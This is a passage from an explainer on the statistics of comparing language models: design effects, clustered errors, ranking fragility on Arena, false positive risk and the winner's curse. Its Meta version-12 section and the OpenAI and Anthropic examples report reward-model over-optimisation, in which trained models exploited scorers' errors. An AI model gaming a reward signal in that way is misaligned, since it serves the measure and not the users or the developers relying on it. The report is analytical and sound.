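| 0.2 | 2.8 | 714 | 2.1 | 50.3% to 57.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 541 | 1.9 | 49.8% to 58.2% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 200 | 1.1 | 47.1% to 60.9% |

With ρ at 0.3, the result is no longer significant, although the votes are the same.

A ρ of 0.2 means that the underlying win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so it might be 76% on one prompt and 32% on another. That seems plausible for two chatbots with different strengths. There is also some evidence from tests with right and wrong answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared naive standard errors with ones that allow for clusters. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. The formula above gives a design effect of about 3.5 and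 a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Votes may cluster more or less than correct answers do, so a developer should estimate ρ from its own data.

Outsiders often can't calculate how uncertain a win rate is. Arena's public data, for example, do not identify voters, and one person may have cast many of the votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out.

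Clustering adds more uncertainty when a few people cast most of the votes. Suppose 90 visitors vote twice each and ten enthusiasts vote 82 times each. The average is ten votes per person, but m should be averaged over votes rather than people, which gives Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, or about 68. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is then 14 instead of 2.8.

Collecting more votes on the same prompts has limited value, because the equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ. With 200 prompts and ρ at 0.2, even a million votes are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Spreading the original 2,000 votes over 2,000 prompts would estimate the win rate more precisely.

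### When raters and prompts both repeat

In most preference studies, each rater judges several prompts and several raters judge each prompt. One solution is two-way clustering, which calculates the variance separately for each kind of cluster and combines them:

variance = variance clustered by rater + variance clustered by prompt − variance clustered by rater–prompt pair

Suppose 100 raters each cast 20 of the 2,000 votes, no rater judges the same prompt twice, and ρ is 0.1 within raters and 0.2 within prompts. The design effect is 2.9 for raters and 2.8 for prompts, so the combined design effect is 2.9 + 2.8 − 1 = 4.7. Subtracting 1 avoids counting the ordinary noise in each vote twice. The interval for the win rate becomes 49.3% to 58.7%.

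Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. To account for variation between prompts, the analyst draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the votes on each prompt drawn. The analyst recalculates the win rate, repeats the process a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To account for variation between raters too, the analyst can instead give every rater and every prompt a random weight, then weight each vote by the product of its rater's weight and its prompt's weight.

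Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, compared bootstrap methods using A/A tests on clicks at Facebook. Both groups in an A/A test get the same treatment, so any significant difference is a false alarm. With two weeks of search data, a bootstrap that treated every observation as independent gave false alarms in nearly half of the comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. Resampling whole users reduced the rate to about 5%.

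Clustering by user alone can give intervals that are too narrow when versions differ, which they did not in these tests. Bakshy and Eckles also simulated a change that helped some ads and hurt others, with no effect on average. In one moderate case, the "95%" intervals from resampling users alone contained the true value 87.5% of the time, while resampling both users and ads gave intervals slightly wider than necessary. New language models usually improve on some prompts and get worse on others, so analysts should cluster by prompt as well as by rater.

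A mixed model estimates the variation directly. A simple version for votes is

log-odds that the new model wins = μ + u_rater + v_prompt

where μ is the general preference and u and v are random differences between raters and between prompts. The fitted model shows how much of the variation comes from each. It typically assumes that the correlation within clusters is the same everywhere. When some clusters are much more alike inside than others, Miller's clustered standard error is safer, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

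A mixed model can also estimate a different average from the one the developer reports. Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 clusters of very different sizes, in which larger clusters had higher rates. The true rate across all observations was 66.7%, but the mixed model estimated 54.7% because it gave every cluster equal weight. If the clusters were a chatbot's users and the observations were their messages, 66.7% would describe the average message and 54.7% the average user. Either could be worth reporting, but a developer should say which average it is using.

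All these methods treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, and "users prefer the new model" is a claim about that population. If a developer only wants to know which model people prefer on 200 particular prompts, differences between prompts are not sampling error, and the interval can be narrower. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, draws this distinction for benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population.

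Published intervals often leave out some sources of uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well models work at a computer's command line, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculated the intervals to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

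### Ratios and percentage changes

The number of thumbs-up per message is a ratio, and both parts vary from user to user. The formula for independent votes doesn't apply, because the company randomised users and not messages. The delta method handles this by approximating the ratio with a straight line near its average. In practice, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Calculate the overall rate R, which is total thumbs-up divided by total messages.
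2. For each user, subtract R times the user's messages from the user's thumbs-up. This gives the number of reactions above or below what the overall rate predicts.
3. Take the standard deviation of these differences across users. Divide it by the average number of messages per user and by the square root of the number of users.

The result is the standard error of R. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, the true standard error was 0.0090. Treating all observations as independent gave 0.0052, and the delta method gave 0.0091.

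Percentage gains are ratios too. In the earlier example of two groups of 50,000 users, the share who gave a thumbs-up rose from 5.0% to 5.3%, a relative gain of 6%. The delta method, which accounts for uncertainty in both the old and new models' rates, gives an interval of 0.4% to 11.6% for that gain.

Fieller's method is an older alternative that avoids the straight-line approximation. It finds every ratio R for which the new average minus R times the old average is not significantly different from zero. Here it gives practically the same range, 0.5% to 11.8%. Deng and colleagues found that both methods had close to the correct 95% coverage once each group had at least 200 observations, and they recommend the delta method because it is simpler.

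But the simulated metrics were not rare events, for which the number of reactions matters more than the number of users. Suppose two equally large groups of users give the old model 20 rare reactions and the new model 30, each from a different user. The gain is 50%, with an interval of −35% to +135% by the delta method and −15% to +187% by Fieller's. Fieller's interval is more accurate because it allows for the possibility that 20 was an unusually high count for the old model, in which case the true gain could be far larger than 50%.

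### Getting more precision from the same test

Judging both models on the same prompts removes a lot of noise. If one model gets easy prompts and the other gets hard ones, the difference in their scores partly reflects the prompts. With the same prompts, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the models' scores. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

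A side-by-side vote is already paired, since one rater sees both answers to the same prompt. But each model could have written a different answer, and the one the rater saw might have been unusually good or bad. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the difference between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both answered the same questions. Either pairing the results by question or averaging several answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

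A preference test can reduce the variance of its win rate by generating several pairs of answers to each prompt and getting votes on each pair. Extra pairs help little once most of the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

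In an A/B test, each user sees only one version, so there is no pair to compare. The analyst can use each user's past behaviour instead. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced this method at Microsoft, and experimenters call it CUPED. If Y is what a user did during the test and X is what the same user did before it, the adjusted outcome is

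Y − θ(X − average X), with θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

Someone who always gives many thumbs-up then counts only for the thumbs-up beyond what their history predicts. Random assignment makes the average X the same in both groups apart from chance, so the adjustment doesn't bias the estimated effect. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows that the best θ multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. If r is 0.5, a test that would have needed 84,000 users per group needs 63,000.

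Actual gains can be smaller. In a large search experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), CUPED cut the variance by 15.5%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.39. The metric was hard to predict because 70% of users never took the action it counted. A language model's predictions cut the variance by only 1.3% on their own and added little to CUPED. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) extends variance reduction to ratios such as thumbs-up per message.

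X has to use data from before the test. If the new model made people write more, adjusting for the number of messages they sent during the test could remove part of the effect. CUPED also doesn't reduce the variance among new users, who have no history.

### Raters who disagree

Careless votes, like votes based on position, pull a win rate towards 50%. If a quarter of raters choose at random and the rest prefer the new model 60% of the time, the lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many votes.

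Raters may also disagree because they want different things. A 55% win rate could mean that all raters are nearly indifferent, or that 55% always choose the new model and 45% always choose the old one. Showing raters some of the same pairs again, in a different order, helps to distinguish these cases, because nearly indifferent raters will often change their choices and raters with firm preferences will not.

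Taking the majority of several votes on each pair of answers reduces random error, but it also changes the win rate. Suppose the new model's answer is better on 60% of prompts, and each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time. With one vote per prompt, the new model's win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. A majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, which gives a win rate of about 56%. With five raters, it is about 57%. The models are the same in each case, so a majority-vote win rate isn't comparable with a single-vote one.

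New prompts usually improve an estimate of average preference more than repeated votes do, as the design effect shows. Repeated votes help more when good prompts are scarce, when the developer wants to know where people disagree, or when the votes will train a reward model that learns from each label.

AI judges disagree too, and collecting more verdicts from one judge doesn't solve this. Messing had three AI models judge 4,676 Arena comparisons, using five versions of the instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, "95%" intervals based on one judge and one version contained the average verdict of the whole panel only 78% of the time. Intervals based on 100 comparisons contained it more often. A larger sample narrows the interval around that judge's average verdict but doesn't reduce the error from having chosen that judge.

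In a separate test of safety ratings, using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Averaging over judges can also bring the result closer to human opinion. In the Arena data, it raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored answers from 1 to 5. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

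### How far a few votes can move a ranking

Leaderboards usually publish one interval per model, and readers check whether two intervals overlap, which can mislead them. If two scores have independent errors and intervals of ±5 points, the interval for their difference is ±7.1 points. A gap of 8 points is therefore significant, even though the intervals overlap.

The discrepancy is larger when both results come from the same prompts. *OSCAR* (2026), on rankings from AI judges, compares methods of predicting human votes. It resamples the prompts and tests every method on the same resampled set. One method had an average error of 0.569, with an interval reaching down to 0.533, well below another method's error of 0.560. The interval for the difference between them still started at 0.002, above zero, because a hard set of prompts raised both errors together.

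Wang points out that a single error bar per model generally can't be right for every comparison on a leaderboard. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise calculates intervals for the differences between models, then uses them to derive the ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build intervals for ranks from tests of each pair of models. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is third to fifth. With many pairs, some differences will look significant by chance, so the tests need a correction. The package *evalci* (2026) applies one across all pairs and can also resample whole clusters.

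A ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to check that it had changed. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and such upsets move a Bradley–Terry score more than losses to equals do.

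| Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena for images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

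These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. First place is fragile mainly when the top two scores are very close, which is also true in rankings of basketball teams. The finding is therefore a good reason to ignore a narrow lead on a leaderboard, but a weak reason to doubt a large one.

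A direct comparison of two models is easier to check. If the new model wins 54% of 2,000 votes, it leads by 1,080 to 920, and someone would have to remove 161 of its wins to put it behind. More generally, if a lead over n votes is significant when the votes are independent, someone would have to remove at least 1.96√n wins to reverse it, or about 88 for 2,000 votes.

Random votes can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of Arena's votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They suggest asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate the models better, and checking vote quality.

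They attribute MT-bench's stability partly to its expert raters and carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, so its top two may simply be further apart. MT-bench has just 80 questions, so each accounts for about 42 of the 3,355 votes. Removing 92 votes is roughly like removing two questions, so a developer with a test like this should also recalculate the ranking with whole questions left out.

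## Checking large gains and selected winners

A confidence interval doesn't account for a logging fault, or for a developer testing 20 versions of a model and reporting only the best. Large gains need the most checking because a fault or a lucky selection may have inflated them.

### Why striking results are usually wrong

Under Twyman's law, a figure that looks interesting or unusual is usually wrong. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) recalls invoking the law many times when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results. About nine times out of ten, they found a problem that invalidated the result. This is one person's estimate from memory, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible.

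Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, and ten of the changes truly raise the primary metric by more than 20%. In another 90 tests, a fault produces an apparent gain of the same size. Then 90 of the company's 100 largest reported gains are wrong, even though more than 99% of its tests are sound. The law works because large true effects are rarer than mistakes, so it is less reliable where large effects are common.

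Large gains are rare in established products. Kohavi, who has seen tens of thousands of experiments, says that a lift (a relative gain) of more than 10% in a key metric is extremely unusual. In *SERM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a new model for judging search results on a large social platform. It raised the share of users who came back within 14 days by 0.0359%, and they count even 0.01% as a meaningful gain on a platform of that size. A reported 20% rise in retention there would almost certainly be a mistake.

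### How often a significant gain is false

Chance also produces false gains, and the false positive risk is the share of apparent successes that are false. According to Kohavi and colleagues, about 8% of the ideas that Airbnb's search team tested were real improvements. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 80 work, and tests with 80% power detect 64 of them. The other 920 have no effect, but 5% will differ significantly from the control by chance, and half of those will look like gains. That makes 23 false gains among 87 apparent successes, or 26.4%.

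In general, let π be the share of ideas with no effect, α the chance that such an idea shows a significant gain, and 1 − β the power. Then

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

α is 0.025 here, half the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, because only gains count as successes. The first four rows below are from Kohavi and colleagues, and the last two apply the same formula to higher success rates.

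| Share of ideas that succeed | 80% power | 50% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Airbnb search) | 26.4% | 36.5% | 59.0% |
| 10% (Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix) | 22.0% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| 15% (Bing) | 15.0% | 22.1% | 41.5% |
| 33% (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| 7 in 8 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The companies' success rates are rough because each company counts successes differently. The risks in the table are averages over all significant results, so a gain with a p-value of 0.04 is more likely to be false than the table shows, and one with a p-value of 0.0001 is much less likely.

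In December 2021 GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B tests, reported that a redesigned web page had raised conversions by 337%. A conversion is a visit that ends in the action the company wants, such as a purchase. Of 82 visitors to the old page, 3 converted, against 12 of 75 visitors to the new one. The p-value was 0.009, but with about 80 visitors per version, the test had only about 3% power to detect a 10% lift. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if a third of all ideas succeed, the false positive risk at that power is 63%. Reducing that risk to 5% would require a p-value threshold of 0.0016. A properly powered test of a 10% lift would have needed 41,642 visitors per version.

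Eighty visitors would be plenty to detect a true lift of 337%, but that lift is the number in dispute. Kohavi and colleagues had never seen a change improve conversions by anything close to this in their tens of thousands of tests, so they based the power calculation on a lift that was plausible before the test. After receiving criticism, GuessTheTest added that the test was underpowered and suggested repeating it.

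Low power also makes real gains look larger than they are. In a small test, an estimate can reach significance only if chance makes it much larger than a typical true effect, which is one form of the winner's curse. In Kohavi's example, Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, tested a button that said "Watch a demo" instead of "Get started". About 22,000 visitors saw each version, and the click-through rate rose from 0.91% to 1.59%, a lift of 75%. Kohavi considers 5% a reasonable lift to plan for with such a change, and the test had 7.3% power to detect it. In 10,000 simulated tests with a true lift of 5%, the significant results showed an average lift of 23%.

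Kohavi suspects that the 75% is also a case of the winner's curse, but the published numbers don't fit that explanation well. With groups this large, the difference between the two rates is more than six standard errors, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁰ rather than the published 0.02. Either one of the published numbers is wrong or someone calculated the p-value in an unusual way. The effect could also be real, since clicks on a single button are much easier to change than sales. But when Kohavi visited the page, it still had the old wording, so Optimizely had apparently not acted on the result.

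### Which base rate suits a new model

An A/B test of a website usually tries one idea, such as new wording on a button. A new version of a model may combine months of changes to its training, and its developers have usually discarded the candidates that did badly in internal tests. Real improvements should therefore be more common among new model versions than among the changes Airbnb tests.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight new versions, and seven of them increased engagement. If each version had been as likely to lower engagement as to raise it, seven or more of the eight would have raised it only 3.5% of the time. If seven in eight new versions really are improvements, fewer than 1% of statistically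 significant gains are false when tests have 80% power.

This success rate is probably too high for most purposes, because it counts only the versions that Meta deployed. The paper doesn't say how many candidates failed an A/B test and never became a version. A developer that tries dozens of small changes to its training data should expect a much larger share of them to fail. The formula is also less useful for models than for buttons, because it assumes that a change either works or does nothing. Two different models are almost never exactly equal, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one.

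Few win rates are available for comparison. Before the launch, human raters preferred each new version of Meta's model to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. xAI's 64.78% and Anthropic's 70% come from releases that the companies chose to advertise. A 65% win rate is therefore believable for a major release, but a developer who sees one after a single round of tuning should look for a fault.

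### Meta's version 12

Meta's team started from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 and repeated the same cycle for each version. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used it to pick good replies as training examples and later to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. In the A/B tests, the team typically gave the new version to a random 10% of users and the old one to another 10% for seven days, which is too short to show whether an effect fades.

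The tests had two main metrics. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged with the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The largest gain in depth for any version was 19.4%.

These lifts would be huge for a search engine, but this product was new and had more room to improve. Some of the gain also came from new features. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10 the model began offering images without being asked, which contributed to a further 2.1%. Depth would also rise if the least active users left, but breadth rose too in the successful versions, which makes that explanation less likely. Since 8.8% and 19.4% are the best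 of eight results, they probably overstate what those versions achieved.

Version 12 was the failure, with breadth rising by a negligible 0.05% and depth falling by 2.9% in the A/B test. Its reward-model win rate against the previous version had been 70.7% on prompts from real users, where successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%, but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

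Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had pushed the model towards replies that their reward model could not score reliably. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies. As the main model's training continues, its replies look less and less like that set, and the training favours those that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

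Researchers had seen this pattern years earlier. In 2020 an OpenAI team trained a model to write summaries, using a reward model to score them. With enough training, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. A chatbot trained against one of these reward models eventually got higher scores from it than from the other.

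Meta's data contain other signs that its reward models were easy to over-optimize against. Before the launch, they gave each new version a win rate of 53.6% to 57.6%, a lead several times larger than human raters gave it. Noise in the human votes may explain part of that gap, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, though many of those choices were close. In a separate experiment, reward models were right about 71% of the time when three annotators agreed, and about 60% of the time on labels from one annotator.

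More signals would not necessarily have revealed the problem. The team also had models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and these models' scores rose from version 7 to version 12. The paper links the failure partly to a surge in emojis, but that surge began with version 11, one of the most successful versions.

After version 12, the team decided that reward-model win rates should stay below 65% and ideally be around 60%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%.) Versions 13 to 15 stayed below 65%, and engagement rose again. But the threshold is based on one failure, and the team also revised its annotator instructions, changed its mix of training data, and decided not to use predicted user reactions as direct rewards at the same time. Another developer's reward model might fail at 58% or still be reliable at 75%. The threshold also doesn't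 apply to win rates from human votes, such as xAI's 64.78%.

The 27-point gap between the two reward-model win rates is a more useful warning for other developers. A model that has really improved should do reasonably well on both sets of prompts, whatever the right threshold is.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually train several variants of a model and release the one with the best score. Suppose there are N variants whose true quality varies with standard deviation τ, and a test measures each one with a standard error of s. If both follow a normal distribution, it is possible to work out how much the winner's score overstates its quality:

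1. The measured scores vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²).
2. On average, the best of N scores is c_N of these standard deviations above the mean. c_N is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.
3. On average, only a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of any measured lead is real. The rest is luck.

The winner's score is therefore too high by about

c_N · s² / √(τ² + s²)

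With 20 variants, and τ and s both equal to 10 rating points, the winner appears to be 26 points (1.87 × 14.1) better than the average variant, but its true advantage is only 13 points.

A developer can reduce s by collecting more votes. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point equals about seven rating points, so 1,000 independent votes give a standard error of about 11 rating points. The next table shows the effect of more votes for 20 variants with τ = 10.

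| Votes per variant | Standard error | Winner's apparent lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

If votes share prompts or raters, s should include the design effect, and the overstatement is larger. A publisher's confidence interval for the winner won't reveal the overstatement, because it is calculated as if the winner were the only variant.

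Picking the highest-scoring variant is still sensible, because the winner in every row is better than average and picking at random would gain nothing. The mistake is to publish the score used to pick the winner as an estimate of how good the model is.

Similar selection happens during training. Meta's team generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which was sometimes one it had overrated. In the formula above, the real gain keeps growing as N increases, so selection from a fixed spread of errors can't explain why version 12 got worse. To explain the decline, the errors must grow as the replies become less familiar to the reward model.

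### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that large developers used this kind of selection to raise their scores on Chatbot Arena. They analysed records of two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that developers could test several unnamed variants in private and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of its models less often than others.

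Singh and colleagues simulated how much picking the best of several variants raises a score. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but only about 50 from testing 20. By the formula, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Arena replied that the simulation's variance was arbitrary and unrelated to the real leaderboard. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

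Arena's number looks about right as an estimate of the gain due to luck. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, a third of them ties, the formula gives about 12 points. That is enough to pass a close rival but far too little to make a mediocre model a leader. If the variants differ in quality, the winner's total lead will be larger, but part of it will reflect a real difference in quality.

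To test the effect on the actual site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. The 17-point difference is only a little more than its standard error. Arena's scores were as accurate as it claimed, but a developer who published only the higher one would still have gained several places by luck.

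Singh and colleagues then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena considers choosing among variants legitimate because helping developers find their best model is part of the site's purpose. That is reasonable if the site's voters resemble the model's eventual users. If they don't, a developer that picks the voters' favourite of 27 variants may end up with a model that suits few other people.

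Training on Arena data can have the same result without any selection. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts like those on Arena. When the share of Arena data in the mixture rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. That limits what the experiment proves about the leaderboard, but it does not explain why the gain failed to carry over to other tasks.

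The best-known dispute involved Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 after testing those 27 variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta made one model public, which ranked second. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site said this was an experimental version that Meta had customised to suit human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site promised to add the downloadable version. The main problem was that the published score belonged to a different model from the one most developers would use, and luck in the voting was a minor problem by comparison.

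Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants and to limit how many each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its rules as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still permit private testing and let a developer withdraw an unreleased model. A model can appear on the leaderboard before its public release only if it is available in Arena's chat and its developer confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it.

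Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. The rules don't define "enough", although Arena had proposed 2,000 votes in its reply to Singh and colleagues. If the final score combines votes from before and after the release, some bias remains. With equal numbers of each, a 13-point overstatement would fall to about 6.5 points. Readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried, which they would need to correct the score themselves.

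### Repeated looks and many metrics

A developer can also select a lucky result from a single model's test by checking it repeatedly and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the two models are equally good, one look gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 25% with 20. In a company where 10% of ideas succeed, five looks would raise the false positive risk from 22% to about 44%, assuming power stays at 80%.

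Stopping early also inflates the win rate. After 200 votes, a win rate has to be about 57% to be significant, compared with about 53% after 1,000 votes. If people prefer the new model 52% of the time and the developer stops at a significant gain after the first 200 votes, the developer will report a win rate of at least 57%.

Testing many metrics creates the same problem. Suppose a new model has no effect on any of 20 independent metrics. The chance of at least one significant gain is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A developer who splits the results by language, topic and type of user gets many more chances to find a false gain. Each group is also smaller than the whole test, so the gains that reach significance are more exaggerated.

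The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues report four metrics from their A/B test, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The fall in negative feedback (p = 0.0001) and both falls in the rate at which people changed their search (p = 0.0023 and 0.0015) meet this threshold, but the gain in retention (p = 0.0278) does not. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated, as these probably are, so the retention gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the other results.

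A correction only works if the analyst counts every comparison, including unpublished ones. In the Optimizely case, the article implied that the company had tested wording on several pages but described only one. Kohavi relays Alex Deng's suggestion that the company also report how many other pages it tested and the spread of their lifts. A developer could do the same for every variant and user group it examined.

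### Confirming that a gain is real

Some of these problems are easiest to prevent before the test begins. In a preregistration, the developer records the primary metric, the baseline model, the prompts, the rule for ties and the number of votes, and does not change them after seeing results. The developer should also record how many variants it will compare and which groups of users it will examine. It can still investigate anything else in the data, as long as it labels those findings as exploratory and confirms them in a new test.

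A developer that wants to be able to stop early can plan a sequential test, which sets a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each look. With five evenly spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Another design makes the threshold extremely strict at first and close to 0.05 at the end, so a test that runs to completion loses very little power. Either way, the developer can end a test quickly if the new model is much worse. Sequential tests don't remove the exaggeration, though, because the tests that stop early for a gain are still the ones with unusually good early votes.

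Shrinkage corrects the estimate itself, by moving it towards what similar tests have found. Suppose a developer's past releases had an average true win rate of 53% against their predecessors, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A new model then wins 60% of 400 votes, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The weight on the new result is

2² / (2² + 2.5²) = 0.39

The estimate becomes 53% + 0.39 × 7 points, or about 55.7%. With 4,000 votes, the weight would be about 0.87 and the estimate about 59%.

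The same method removes the winner's curse when a developer chooses among variants, if the developer has estimated τ correctly. In the earlier example, the weight was one half, which reduces an apparent lead of 26 points to the correct 13. Microsoft's experimentation platform uses past experiments in a related way, to calculate the probability that an effect is real. But shrinkage relies on each change being similar to earlier ones, and occasionally one isn't. For example, the initial estimate would have left out most of the 12% revenue gain from Bing's longer ad headlines.

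Running the experiment again established that gain. A replication with fresh users or votes gives an estimate that selection hasn't inflated, if the analyst leaves out the original data. It also lowers the false positive risk. For Airbnb's search team, 26.4% of significant gains would be false after one test at 80% power, but only about 1% of those that were significant again in a second test would be. At 20% power, the second test would reduce the risk from 59% to about 15%. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the team used a p-value threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

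Published gains are often hard to reproduce. Kohavi and colleagues cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. In June 2024 Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer started a project to check popular website changes that people had claimed produced large lifts. They ran ten large A/B tests of four kinds of change. In *A/B Testing Replication Crisis*, the announcement of a March talk, Kohavi (2026) reports that they had expected the claims to be exaggerated and that the effects were still "surprisingly small". The announcement gives no figures for the individual tests, and four kinds of change are a small sample, but the result fits what the winner's curse predicts for claims based on small experiments.

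A model developer can replicate a win rate more easily than most companies can repeat an A/B test, because it can collect new votes on both models at any time. The replication should use new prompts and raters, and ideally different software to record the votes. Reusing faulty logging would reproduce the fault, and raters who liked the first set of answers for being long will probably like the second set for the same reason.

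## Finding out why people preferred the new model

Repeating the experiment can confirm that people prefer the new model, but it may not show whether the model's answers are more accurate or just longer, better formatted, warmer or more flattering. The reason matters because later training on similar votes will strengthen whichever qualities led people to prefer the model.

### Splitting the votes by length

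Suppose that the new model's answer is the longer one in 70% of comparisons. It wins 60% of those and 45% of the others, so its overall win rate is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%

Statisticians call this kind of split stratification, and it lets the analyst weight the groups differently. With equal weights, the win rate is (60% + 45%) / 2, or 52.5%, which estimates how the new model would do if it wrote the longer answer only half the time. Its lead over 50% falls from 5.5 points to 2.5.

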